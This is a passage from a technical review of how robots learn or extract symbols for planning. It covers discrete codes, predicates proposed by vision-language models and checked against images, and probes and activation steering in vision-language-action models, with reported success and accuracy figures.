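The first problems combine on/off choices, or switches, such as which finger touches which face of a cube, with linear constraints on movement. A solver can quickly work out the movement once every switch is fixed, but each added switch doubles the number of combinations. The algorithm looks for a few sums and differences of switches to use as symbols. Fixing these symbols must let the solver treat the remaining switches as continuous numbers and still get whole-number answers. Total unimodularity, which requires every square block of the relevant matrix to have determinant −1,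 0 or 1, guarantees this. If the matrix fails this condition, the algorithm first tries to rewrite its existing symbols. If that does not help, it isolates a smallest block that violates the condition and makes one of the switches in it a symbol. In a worked example with four switches, it produces the symbols z₄, z₁ − z₂ and z₃.

Pan and colleagues extend the idea to trained networks that assign a cost to each possible movement. One can picture the costs as heights in a landscape with several valleys. A region counts as easy if, from any starting point in it, some path gets close to the region's lowest point without ever climbing more than τ above the lowest level reached so far. If crossing the ridge between two valleys takes a larger climb, the algorithm places a cut between them, and the side of the cut on which a movement falls becomes a symbol.

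On six tasks with explicit switches, the resulting planner succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials and ran 1.3 to 4.8 times as fast as a solver without symbols. Four other symbol-based methods were slower than using no symbols. For the networks, Pan and colleagues added symbols to diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. On an obstacle course, the number of searches needed to reliably come close to the best movement fell from about seven to two. On a task of pushing an object into alignment, the success rate dropped from 94% to 84%, but recovered when the algorithm took 20% more samples.

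Some of the symbols are easy to interpret. In a task with a T-shaped block, one symbol is the number of contacts that turn the block one way minus the number that turn it the other way, which the researchers read as "clockwise push". They also wrote nine versions of this task by hand, with 127 on/off factors in all, and checked which factors their symbols determined. These factors had a clear human meaning more often than the others did, and disabling them reduced the robot's success more. This suggests that the choices a solver cannot postpone overlap with the ones people have words for. But experts chose all 127 factors, for a single task, so the overlap may be smaller where nobody has supplied meaningful variables.

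The symbols also let a user steer the robot. Pan and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, to label each region based on recordings from it. One label was "pushing from outside". A user who wants that behaviour fixes the corresponding symbol, and the controller searches only that region. On the obstacle course, all steered runs succeeded, and 94% or 100% of them followed the user's preference, depending on which preference it was. On the alignment task, 75% and 83% of runs succeeded, and 75% and 81% of those successes matched the preference, so the labels were useful but far from exact.

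Curved cuts can reduce the number of symbols and raise the success rate, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate cuts move complexity from the network into the symbols and make them harder to interpret. The symbols also depend on the solver. The alignment task needed four symbols with τ at 0.25, but when τ was 1.00, which assumes a solver that can cross higher ridges, the algorithm found none and the robot succeeded 94% of the time. A sufficiently capable solver would therefore leave people with no symbols to read, which supports Kambhampati and colleagues' view that whether a machine needs symbols is a separate question from whether people do.

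### A name is a hypothesis about a code

Researchers chose the names "rollable" and "insertable" in DeepSym by looking at which objects shared a code. Anyone who uses such a name to predict how the code will behave in unexamined cases can be wrong. Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest reading the pair bit as "larger-than", because it is true when the lower object is a cup larger than the object above. However, it is also true when the upper object is a small cup. They traced this to the training data, in which a small cup barely moves whatever it lands on. The bit helps the decoder in both situations, but a person who read it as "larger-than" would sometimes be wrong about the sizes.

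Translating a learned rule into English can introduce mistakes. The *DeepSym* article explains one rule in English and gives the upper and lower objects the same code, 11, although the rule has different codes for them. The planner never uses the English version, so such a mistake doesn't affect the robot and can easily go uncorrected.

A torus is a better test of a name. In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, a robot learned codes from a ball, a cube and long blocks in three orientations, then encountered new objects. The image encoder gave the torus the ball's code. But the torus did not roll freely when the robot pushed it, and after three trial interactions its behaviour fitted the cube's code best. The robot was significantly more successful at stacking the torus and a T-shaped block when it based its plans on their behaviour rather than their images.

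During training, "looks like a ball" and "behaves like a ball" picked out the same objects, so either was a reasonable name for the code. The torus separated the two descriptions. Labels from a vision-language model have the same problem, and a model given only video has no access to the forces that may have shaped a code. Researchers can test any of these names by using it to make predictions and counting the failures, as the steering experiment in effect did. Some newer systems avoid naming symbols afterwards by writing predicates in words from the start, though people still have to check what those predicates respond to. A code may also carry information that its name does not cover, a problem known as leakage.

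### When the actions have no names either

DeepSym's robot started with actions that people had defined. The system in *Joint Discovery* also learns codes for actions. It uses five bits for an arm movement and three for an object. Its decoder predicts the whole course of an interaction, including the object's position, the force on the wrist and contact with the gripper. A search program then uses a table of the predicted position for each object code, action code and moment. Because the table includes intermediate moments, a plan can stop an action partway through.

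In simulation, this system stacked four familiar objects successfully in 40% to 70% of attempts, depending on the object, while Diffusion Policy, an end-to-end method, succeeded in 17% to 38%. The advantage was smaller on five new objects, where the system succeeded in 31% to 56% of attempts and Diffusion Policy in 16% to 54%. Discrete codes evidently did not prevent precise movement here, and they let the system handle a new object after three trials without retraining.

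A person reading a plan, though, sees each step as a five-bit code and a stopping time. The codes were fairly easy to sort into pushes and pick-and-place movements, probably because the robot's random exploration consisted of scripted versions of both. The system also has no PDDL operators, which the researchers list as future work. Without operators, there are no preconditions to explain why one step follows another.

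### Checking plans made from lossy symbols

Another line of work kept the operators and extended DeepSym to more objects. Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur used attention, which some neural networks use to weigh how much one item should influence another, and forced each weight to be 0 or 1. Each weight then serves as a relation between two objects, and the number of objects can vary. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) builds on this network and measures what is lost by using the binary codes.

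The same architecture predicted the effect of an action with an average error of 3.34 cm when trained with a binary middle layer and 2.01 cm when trained with a continuous one. The 1.3 cm difference matters in tasks where every block must end up within 5 cm of its goal, especially since errors can build up over several steps.

The binary codes also group situations in which the same action has different results. The earlier system kept only the most frequent result for each operator. Dogangun and colleagues kept all the results with their frequencies, drew 100 different PDDL files from them, and ran a planner on each. This raised success from 62% to 72% on problems generated with one action, but only from 22% to 29% on those with five.

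Before the robot moves, the continuous network simulates each candidate plan, starting with the one the planner found most often. The system accepts a plan if the predicted final arrangement is within 7 cm of the goal. Accepted plans succeeded 94.2% of the time, and 90.9% of rejected plans failed when the researchers tried them. If no plan passes, the system ignores the symbols and searches with the continuous network instead.

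The complete system solved 82% of two-action problems and 60% of five-action problems. When it could observe the result of each action and replan, those figures rose to 91% and 72%. Without replanning, its success rate did not differ significantly from that of continuous search alone, so the symbols made planning faster but not more reliable. The symbols were enough to solve about 60% of problems, and planning with them took an average of 6 milliseconds, compared with 0.93 seconds for continuous search. With four objects, the complete system's average planning time over all problems was 4.75 seconds, compared with 8.58 seconds for continuous search.

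When the symbolic planner succeeds, a program can trace the plan through its operators, but the decision to trust the plan comes from a network with no readable symbols. When the system falls back on continuous search, it produces a list of movements but no symbolic reasons for them. People can, however, check the verifier's predicted position for every block after every step. In one example, the verifier rejected the most probable plan because it predicted that a pink block would land out of line. The robot then carried out the next plan, which worked.

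## Predicates that a vision-language model writes in words and code

A system that uses a vision-language model (VLM) can name a symbol first and ground it afterwards. Suppose a robot fails to brew coffee with the jug on the table and succeeds with the jug in the machine. A VLM shown pictures of both attempts might propose a predicate called `JugInMachine`. In DeepSym, by contrast, a network produced a two-bit code, and researchers then looked for an English word that fitted it.

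In *VisualPredicator*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had simulated robots learn predicates for planning. Each robot starts with working skills, the positions of objects and a few predicates, chiefly those that appear in its goals. It has to find the other predicates, and the conditions and effects of its skills, by trying things out. The learned predicates, which the researchers call "neuro-symbolic predicates", are short Python programs, some of which ask a vision-language model a question about an image.

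### A predicate and an operator

This is one of the invented predicates, in simplified code:

```
def JugInMachine(jug, machine, state):
    if RobotHolding(jug, state):
        return False
    picture = crop(state.image, [jug, machine])
    return ask_vlm("{jug} is placed inside {machine}", picture)
```

The first test uses another predicate to check whether the robot is holding the jug, since a jug in the robot's hand cannot be in the machine. If the robot is not holding it, the program crops the camera image to the two objects and asks the VLM whether the sentence is true. The software draws a number on each object so that the question refers to a particular jug. It also supplies the previous image, the robot's last action and the previous answer, because a single image can be ambiguous. For example, if the robot's arm hides the handle, it is hard to tell whether the gripper is holding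 the jug or is just next to it.

Other predicates need no image. `OnPlate` holds for a block that rests on a plate or on another block that is on the plate, so the program checks each block down the stack. `BlocksDistributedEvenly` counts the blocks on two plates and compares the totals. The software derives such predicates from other facts, so they can be preconditions of an operator but never need to be listed as its effects.

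The learned operator for switching on the coffee machine looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action turn-machine-on
  :parameters (?m - coffee_machine ?j - jug ?r - robot)
  :precondition (JugInMachine ?j ?m)
  :effect (JugFilled ?j))
```

If the jug is in the machine, switching the machine on fills the jug. A reader can understand this rule as written, without averaging 200 sampled images as the researchers did to interpret the cupboard robot's symbols.

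Readable names also expose mistakes. The paper's example model contains a second operator for the same skill, with the same precondition, whose effects remove the jug from the machine. Starting a coffee machine does not remove its jug, so the likely cause is a misjudged image. The model also has four operators for pouring. All of them require the robot to hold a full jug, but they differ on whether the jug is still full afterwards and whether the robot still holds it. A planner can use whichever version suits the goal. A reader can spot this conflict with everyday knowledge of pouring, but it would be much harder to find among Latplan's propositions `z0` to `z199`.

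### Learning from failed plans

At first the operators are almost empty, so the planner treats nearly any sequence of skills as possible. The robot tries the plans and records which skills succeed and which fail. If a round solves no more training tasks than the one before, the software prompts the VLM for new predicates.

Liang and colleagues' system prompts a vision-language model (VLM) for predicates in three ways. The first prompt shows states in which a skill worked and states in which it failed, and requests code that predicts the outcome. Liang and colleagues found that VLMs often missed the relevant difference, especially in simulated scenes unlike their training images. The second prompt therefore shows the scene before and after a skill succeeds and requests a description of what changed. This is easier, but it cannot reveal a property that never changes, such as an object's material.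 The third prompt contains no pictures and requests logical extensions of existing predicates, which produces derived predicates such as `OnPlate`.

Many of the proposals are useless. To choose among them, the software learns operators from a candidate set of predicates Ψ and scores the set roughly as

score(Ψ) = (successes allowed + failures ruled out) / (all attempts) − α|Ψ|,

where α is a small penalty for each predicate. Once the robot has enough successful plans, the software switches to Silver and colleagues' criterion, which rewards efficient planning. In one coffee-making run, the robot began with 800 failed plans and had none after eight rounds. It kept 9 of 46 candidates, including `JugUpright` and a separate predicate for "not upright".

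The choice of preconditions affects whether the rules carry over to new tasks. An older method keeps as a precondition every fact that was true whenever a skill succeeded. If a robot has learned with only one cup, this can produce a rule that the jug must be in the machine before the robot pours. Given several cups, the robot then returns the jug to the machine before each pour, which almost doubles the length of its plans. As the number of cups grows, it eventually fails. The new method looks for the shortest precondition that separates successes from failures, and requires only that the jug contain coffee.

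### Tests with more objects

Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains, with five training runs and 50 test tasks per run. The percentages below are for test tasks that are harder than the training tasks:

| Domain | Training and test tasks | Invented predicates | Hand-written model | Object features only | No invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Cover 2, then 3 targets with blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
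| Blocks | Build towers from 3–4, then 5–6 blocks | 96% | 94% | 7% | 1% |
| Cover Heavy | As Cover, but some blocks are too heavy | 97% | 100% | 46% | 37% |
| Coffee | Fill 1, then 2–3 cups | 65% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Balance | Balance 2 or 4, then 4 or 6 blocks to start a machine | 100% | 100% | 20% | 25% |

The "object features" version could use positions and similar measurements but could not query a VLM or write derived predicates. Balance shows the benefit most clearly. The robot was not told why the machine would not start, but it learned that the two plates must hold equal numbers of blocks.

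The paper describes the method's success rates as near-perfect, which is fair for every domain except Coffee. The robot in the example run solved its Coffee training tasks without a failed plan, but across runs the method solved only 65% of tasks with more cups, slightly less than the version without image questions.

Two other baselines had no symbolic model. ViLa, in which a VLM writes the plan directly, tried to take blocks from the middle of a stack and to pick up a block that the robot already held. MAPLE, which learns by trial and error which skill to use next, could not handle more objects than it had trained with. It was therefore tested only on tasks like those in training, where it still did poorly with a similar amount of experience.

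Derived predicates are incompatible with the planner's usual way of estimating the distance to a goal, so the planner examined an average of 1.1 million states per problem in Blocks, compared with about nine in Cover.

Some rules are readable but too narrow. In a version of Cover Heavy where black blocks are light and white ones are heavy, the operator for picking up a block requires `IsBlack`. The rule works there because colour matches weight. A reader can predict from it that the robot would try to lift a heavy black block but not a light white one.

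### Finding out that a predicate is missing

*SkillWrapper* has a more precise test for when to ask for a new predicate. For each skill, let I be the set of states from which it actually succeeds and Φ the set from which the learned operators predict success. Let β be the set of states that count as success and Ξ the learned version of that set. The model is correct if Φ = I and Ξ = β for every skill.

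A correct model is sound, meaning that its plans have the effects it predicts. It is also complete, meaning that if some sequence of skills can reach a goal, the model contains a matching plan. The soundness result does not cover cases where two operators for the same skill both apply but predict different effects, which happens with the coffee robot's four pouring operators.

The robot cannot inspect I or β, but its own attempts can reveal a mismatch. Suppose that stacking succeeds from state s₁ and fails from state s₂, so that

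s₁ ∈ I and s₂ ∉ I, but s₁ ∈ Φ and s₂ ∈ Φ.

The operators predicted success both times, so the software sends both pictures to the VLM and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. It also asks for one when a success and a failure produce the same change in the symbolic state. This second trigger matters for skills that no other skill depends on, such as spreading peanut butter. The software keeps a new predicate only if operators that use it fit enough of the recorded attempts.

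This method needs informative failures as well as successes. A VLM proposes several sequences of at least 15 skills, and the software gives each sequence two scores:

balance = −|r̂ − r*| and coverage = H(Q′) − H(Q).

Here r̂ is the predicted share of skills that will succeed and r* is the desired share, such as one half. Q counts how often one skill has followed another, Q′ adds the proposed sequence, and H is entropy, which is higher when the counts are more even. The software picks at random among the sequences that no other sequence beats on both scores. With purely random exploration, the robot solved 4% of easy problems in a simulated kitchen and none of the hard ones. It rarely had a patty on the stove and an empty hand at the same time, which cooking requires.

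Once the software has resolved every conflicting pair, the model agrees with all attempts so far. Another theorem shows that errors on new attempts approach zero as data accumulates, but it assumes that the VLM labels every predicate correctly.

In the simulated kitchen, *SkillWrapper* solved 74% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% for operators written by an expert. It also recognized every impossible problem, while ViLa recognized only 20%. Random exploration also recognized them all, but only because its model was too poor to produce many plans.

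The researchers then tested the system on a real robot arm with a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. The system learned in three small scenes, each with some of the objects, and solved 77% of the test problems there, compared with 67% for the expert's operators. In a scene with all five objects, it needed an average of four plans per problem, compared with 5.3 for the expert's model. These results come from three runs with five problems of each kind, so the lead over the expert is uncertain. The researchers suggest that a VLM may judge predicates more accurately when it has written them itself.

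A second robot, with two arms, learned to open a jar, scoop out peanut butter and spread it on bread. It overtook the baselines within five rounds of learning, even though it could not undo some mistakes, such as dropping the knife.

The two-armed robot's operators are in plain English but are longer than necessary. The scooping operator has 11 preconditions, while the expert's version has five. For example, the jar must be both `HeldByRobot` and `InLeftGripper`, and both `LidOff` and not `Closed`. The software does not remove synonyms or opposites, so a reader has to work out which conditions add anything.

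### How often the names are true

*SkillWrapper* measured accuracy by comparing the VLM's answers with the images by hand. It counted a predicate as correct in an image only if the VLM answered correctly for every relevant object. Average accuracy was 86.7% for the single arm and 98.5% for the two-armed robot.

The single arm's average was lower because of two of its six predicates, `holding` and `gripper_empty`, which were right only 60% of the time and caused all the planning failures. The other four, including `mug_full` and `plate_is_dirty`, were right every time. The researchers traced the errors to the sponge, which was probably too close in colour to the background. Every operator the arm had learned includes `holding`, `gripper_empty` or both in its preconditions.

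A simple check for contradictions would probably have missed the problem, because the VLM's errors are consistent with each other. If it fails to detect the sponge, it wrongly classifies the gripper as empty and the robot as not holding anything.

Accuracy also depended on the viewing conditions, the objects and the model. With the camera close to the objects, the VLM made no errors on the single arm's predicates, but from further away its accuracy on `holding` fell to 80%. Heavy shadow reduced accuracy on `InContainer` to 73% on the two-armed robot. When the researchers swapped in new objects, accuracy on `stacked_on` fell to 73%, and they note that a VLM may mistake a very small plate for a saucer. Another VLM, Qwen3-VL, was better than GPT-5 at detecting a full gripper but worse at judging whether the plate was dirty. Each of these tests used few images, but an accuracy figure for a predicate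 still means little unless the camera, lighting and model are reported with it.

Liang and colleagues found an even clearer gap between naming a property and recognizing it. They first planned to make the light and heavy blocks from different materials. The VLM proposed the sensible predicates `IsWood` and `IsMetal` but could not apply them consistently to the simulated images. It also had trouble with black and white blocks, and the problem went away only when the blocks were green and red. The VLM could not reliably judge whether the coffee jug was full either, so the researchers supplied `JugFilled` themselves. They expected real photographs to be easier. The perfect score for `mug_full` on the later robot is consistent with that, though that robot also used a newer VLM.

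### Training the classifier as well

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, separated the effect of good names from the effect of good classifiers. They tested Pix2Pred, a system by Athalye and colleagues, on clearing a table and retrieving objects from clutter. In Pix2Pred, a VLM both proposes predicates and judges from images whether they hold. The system did not propose `HandEmpty`, an essential predicate, and could not learn a usable model.

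Wang and colleagues then gave Pix2Pred a correct set of predicates. On unseen tasks, it found a working plan in 33% of table-clearing trials and 18% of retrieval trials. When they also supplied the correct truth values for some of the predicates, those figures rose to 73% and 87%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in grounding the predicates. A rival group ran this test, and it used GPT-4o, so a newer VLM might do better.

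UniPred trains a classifier for each predicate instead of getting its truth value from a vision-language model. A language model first predicts which skills make the predicate true, which make it false and which leave it unchanged. For a predicate meant to represent "this toy is on the table", picking up the toy should change it from true to false, and pushing the box should have no effect. Let v and v′ be the classifier's outputs before and after a skill. Training penalizes any difference between v and v′ where the predicted effect is "no change". It pushes v towards 0 and v′ towards 1 for "becomes true", and v towards 1 and v′ towards 0 for "becomes false".

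Nobody has to label the images. A high remaining error suggests the guess about effects was wrong, so the software sends the error to the language model, which proposes a different pattern. With 20 demonstrations per task, the system found working plans for 92% and 98% of unseen tasks. On the real robot, it scored 0.78 for clearing the table and 0.87 for retrieval, where 1 means success at the first attempt and later successes count for less. A person who chose each skill by hand scored 0.87 and 0.95.

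The language model mainly saved time. When Wang and colleagues added their procedure for selecting predicates to a method that searches for effects without a language model, that method reached 90% and 96% on the same planning tests. In a simulated tool-use domain, both approaches solved every task, but learning took 3.3 hours with the language model and 12.5 hours without it.

Better classifiers came at some cost in readability. In the paper's worked example, the rule that the table must be free of toys before the robot wipes it is

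∀ ?toy. ¬P_toy_table_0(?toy, ?table).

A reader can infer from the name that the predicate relates a toy to a table, but not that it means "on". Training also constrains only the points at which the predicate's value changes. If toys in the demonstrations always move between the table and the box, a classifier that detects "outside the box" could fit just as well. This is an example of the wider problem of reasoning shortcuts.

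### Facts that no image shows

Some tasks need a predicate that no classifier could determine from the current image. In an oil change, the cap is on the engine at the start and must be on it at the end. If the goal is only `(IsFastened cap)`, it is already true, and the planner returns an empty plan. *PDDL-ART* gives this example and proposes a predicate such as `IsOpenedOnce`, which records that the robot has removed the cap at some point.

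The system writes a complete PDDL model from one demonstration, a short task description and a list of action names. To evaluate a predicate, the VLM can choose to look at images, measure distances between objects or retrieve the last recorded truth value of a fact. *SkillWrapper* instead instructs its VLM to propose only properties visible in the scene. This makes its predicates easier to check against a photograph, but it excludes predicates like `IsOpenedOnce`, which depend on past events. To check those, a person needs a record of what happened, and an early error in that record can affect every later step.

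Before any corrections, none of ten attempts at the oil change produced a plan that matched the demonstrated task, and three produced an empty plan. The system then checked the PDDL syntax, ran a planner, compared the initial state with the first image and compared the plan with the task description. These checks raised the number of matching plans to three. When the system also ran the plan in simulation and compared the result with the demonstration, the number rose to nine.

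Across six simulated tasks, *PDDL-ART* succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a VLM that reasoned step by step and wrote the plan directly. Nearly all of the difference came from changing an oil filter (80% versus 30%) and changing the oil (90% versus 60%). On three of the other tasks, both approaches succeeded every time. Each symbolic model covers only the task in its demonstration, and its predicates and rules may not suit a different job in the same workshop.

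### Catching a false predicate

The comparison with the demonstration checks that the groundings are consistent. For each action in the plan, *PDDL-ART* finds the part of the demonstration where the arm's movement was most similar. The VLM then evaluates the action's preconditions and effects in both recordings. If the cap counts as fastened after the unscrewing step in one recording and unfastened in the other, either the model or a judgement about the images must be wrong. The software reports the mismatch and requests a correction.

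This check can miss errors because the same VLM judges both recordings. If the VLM overlooked a sponge in both, its answers would match. The paper also warns that a false judgement could trigger a correction that damages a valid part of the model.

An independent signal would be more useful. If the gripper's sensors confirm that it has closed around something but the VLM reports an empty gripper, the conflict suggests that the classifier is wrong. Giving the VLM the previous action, as Liang and colleagues do, can improve its answers when an arm blocks the view. But the VLM may then infer from "pick up jug" that the robot holds the jug, which makes its answer weaker evidence that the action worked.

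People can check a predicate without reading its code by looking at photographs with the VLM's answers beside them. A handful of photographs would have shown the sponge errors. GPT-5 was 60% accurate on `holding` in one set of five, so it got two wrong. Reading the operators would not have revealed the problem, because a condition such as "the robot must be holding the sponge to wipe the plate" is sensible.

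Spoken corrections can also become test cases. In *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a person watches the robot and comments on what it proposes to do. If the person objects that a coaster is too large to pick up, GPT-4 creates the predicate `obj_graspable`, writes Python code for it using measurements such as the object's bounding box, and records that it is false for the coaster. If the code later returns "true" for the coaster, GPT-4 revises it. In the hardest tests, the robot succeeded 73% of the time in simulation and 40% in the real world. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so those rates are weak evidence about current systems. The procedure still lets someone who cannot program correct the meaning of a symbol, as long as that person is watching when the robot gets it wrong.

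## Reading symbols out of an end-to-end robot policy

A planner that receives only `(locked d1)` loses the robot's other sensory information about the door. One way to avoid this loss is to let a neural network control the robot directly, and to read symbols from the network's internal activity. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tried this with OpenVLA, an open-source robot controller released in 2024, and sent the symbols to a separate reasoning program. Reading the symbols does not change how the robot moves, so it does not reduce performance. But because the network does not use the extracted symbols, they may have little to do with how it selects movements.

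### How a vision-language-action model works

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a vision-language model trained further on recordings of robots doing tasks. OpenVLA was trained on nearly a million of these recordings. At each step it receives a camera image and a written instruction. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, which a language model, Llama 2, processes together with the words. The language model then outputs a code for seven numbers that specify how far to move and rotate the gripper and whether to open or close it. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

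*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a second design, which the newer model π0.5 uses, in which a separate network called the action expert generates a continuous stretch of movement from the internal activations of a vision-language model. Neither design contains a list of facts that a person could look up.

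The failures of an end-to-end robot policy are hard to explain. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang describe a vision-language-action (VLA) model that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres, the model put the soup on the floor.

### Sixty-six probes

Each time OpenVLA chooses a movement, its language model produces 33 hidden states, one before the first layer and one after each of the 32 layers. Each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Lu and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from such a vector, and left OpenVLA itself unchanged. A probe computes

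ŷ = σ(W**h** + **b**),

where **h** is the hidden state, W and **b** are learned, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each entry of ŷ is the estimate for one fact. With one probe for facts about objects and one for facts about actions at each hidden state, there were 66 in all.

Each of the 224 object facts applies a predicate such as `on`, `inside`, `left-of` or `open` to particular things in the scene. The 12 action facts record whether the robot has grasped an object and which object it should move towards. For example, while the robot carries a bowl to a plate, `grasped(bowl_1)` and `should-move-towards(plate_1)` should be true and `on-table(bowl_1)` should be false.

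The data came from ten simulated tasks. In each, the robot had to put a black bowl on a plate, and the instruction identified the bowl by its location, such as beside a ramekin. Lu and colleagues ran OpenVLA until it had succeeded five times at each task, for a total of 50 successful episodes. Programs with access to the simulator labeled every frame. The researchers assigned each whole episode to either training or testing, because neighboring frames are nearly identical and splitting them between the two sets would have made the test too easy.

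Probes read both object facts and action facts with accuracy above 0.90 at most layers, and accuracy was clearly lower only at the hidden state before the first layer. Lu and colleagues had expected probes to read object facts best from early layers and action facts best from later ones, after the network had combined the image with the instruction. They suspect that their data varied too little to show this difference. Across the ten tasks, only the two black bowls changed places, and the destination was always the same plate.

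The expected division between layers that work on the task and layers that work on control may also not exist. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined which words and movement codes individual neurons promote in two VLAs. They found movement codes in every layer, though most often in the last, and concluded that there is no sharp switch from task to control.

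### Passing the facts to a reasoner

Lu and colleagues picked the hidden state with the best object probe and the one with the best action probe. While the robot works, these two probes send their results to DIARC, a cognitive architecture (a program that stores explicit beliefs, reasons about them and handles user requests). A screen shows the camera picture beside the current facts, with newly true ones in green and newly false ones in red. Users can later scroll back to any moment and compare the facts with the picture.

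DIARC can also check for contradictions. The probe estimates each fact separately, so it can report both `on(bowl_1, plate_1)` and `inside(bowl_1, drawer_1)`. Given a rule that a bowl cannot be in two places, DIARC can infer that at least one report is false. The rule doesn't show which one, or whether the robot is about to make a mistake. The check would also miss errors that are consistent with each other, as when the probe overlooked the sponge and reported "holding" as false and "gripper empty" as true. Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to have DIARC intervene when it finds a contradiction.

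The reasoner also lacks the operators a planner needs to look ahead. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that probes like these read the present state but do not predict how an action will change it. They define a probe that takes a proposed movement as well as the hidden state and estimates a future quantity, such as an object's height after the movement. They prove that a suitable internal representation can exist under certain conditions. In a later version of OpenVLA, linear probes of this kind were competitive with more flexible ones.

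### What accuracy above 90% leaves open

Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames, but did not otherwise balance true and false cases. Suppose a fact is true in 50 of 1,000 frames:

| | Always answers "false" | A useful probe |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 96% |

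The accuracies differ by one point, although the first classifier never detects anything. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of true cases found, which is 0% for the first classifier and 80% for the useful probe. Precision is the share of positive reports that are correct, which is 57% for the useful probe. Lu and colleagues report only accuracy, averaged over all the facts that share a predicate.

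The later layers seem to add information. A probe placed before the first layer could also have learned to give the more common answer every time, yet its accuracy was clearly lower, so such guessing probably does not explain the whole result. The published averages do not show how much the later layers add for any particular fact.

Some of that information may come from recognizing the task. The same ten tasks appear in training and testing, and the instruction often states where the bowl is. A probe could learn which layout goes with each instruction without reading anything about the objects' positions. New layouts would test this, and Lu and colleagues plan to collect them.

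Later studies used stronger comparisons. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, found that OpenVLA's internal activations predicted changes in the scene better than a baseline built from embeddings. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave a feature a name such as "gripper closing next" only if it matched that description with a minimum precision and recall, then checked the name on new runs. For OpenVLA, the names had to hold with a precision of at least 0.9 for unseen starting positions and an unseen task. Some did, while the same procedure found no valid names in an untrained copy of the model.

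### Decoding a fact and showing that the policy uses it

A probe can be accurate even if the network never uses what the probe detects. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three properties. A fact is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from ordinary data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe stays correct when someone changes the inputs the fact depends on. It is *steerable* if writing a new value into the activations makes the robot act as if that value were true. Lu and colleagues tested only weak decodability.

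Bhardwaj and colleagues applied these tests to task progress in π0.5, measured as the share of the time remaining. Their first probe predicted it with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. They then kept the images the same but changed the instruction from, say, "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The probe's output barely changed, so it was probably relying on the images alone. A second probe, trained on swapped instructions and a different layer, did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

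To test steering, they shifted the activation **z** along the probe's direction **w**:

**z̃** = **z** + (ζ′ − ζ) **w** / ‖**w**‖²,

where ζ is the current value and ζ′ is the desired one. This guarantees that the probe's own reading changes by the intended amount. But probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's movements did not become those of a later stage in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one direction, layer and strength, so a different edit might still work.

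Similar shifts do work for other properties. Buurmeijer and colleagues used π0.5 on a real arm to pick up a mug full of coffee. The unmodified model took it by the handle in 14% of runs and otherwise by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. Asking for the handle in the instruction raised the figure to 46%, and shifting the activations raised it to 74%. In another test, the robot chose between a banana and a metal fork for a blender. It picked the banana in 52% of runs without the shift and in all 50 runs with it. This is good evidence that these activations influence the choice, but Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that the ability to read a property and the ability to control it are independent.

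Activating a named feature can even have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. Ahmed and colleagues held single named features at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion features in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps with the named movement from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the robot moved along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Activating the feature for movement in the positive *x* direction cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but anyone who used the name to predict the effect of an intervention would have been wrong.

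Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer affects a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, information at the objects' positions influenced the answer even though probes could barely read it. Probes could easily read the information at those positions in the final layers, but it did not influence the answer. Lu and colleagues chose their two hidden states by probe accuracy, which is sensible for a display but does not show that the policy relies on them.

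Grant and colleagues found a particularly large gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses to act. In each of the five VLAs they studied, a probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. The models relied on the instruction mostly when the scene did not make the task obvious.

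Grant and colleagues then recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it was running another. The robot's movements matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time for π0.5 and 96.4% for a later version of OpenVLA, but only a little over half the time for two other models. They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm after moving the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, even when nothing was there.

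So activations that seem to encode "move towards the bowl" may instead encode "move to this spot". In any one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, both descriptions probably fit nearly the same movements, so their probe for `should-move-towards(bowl_1)` could be highly accurate whichever one the activations encode. They did not intervene on the activations to find out which it is.

### Catching failures

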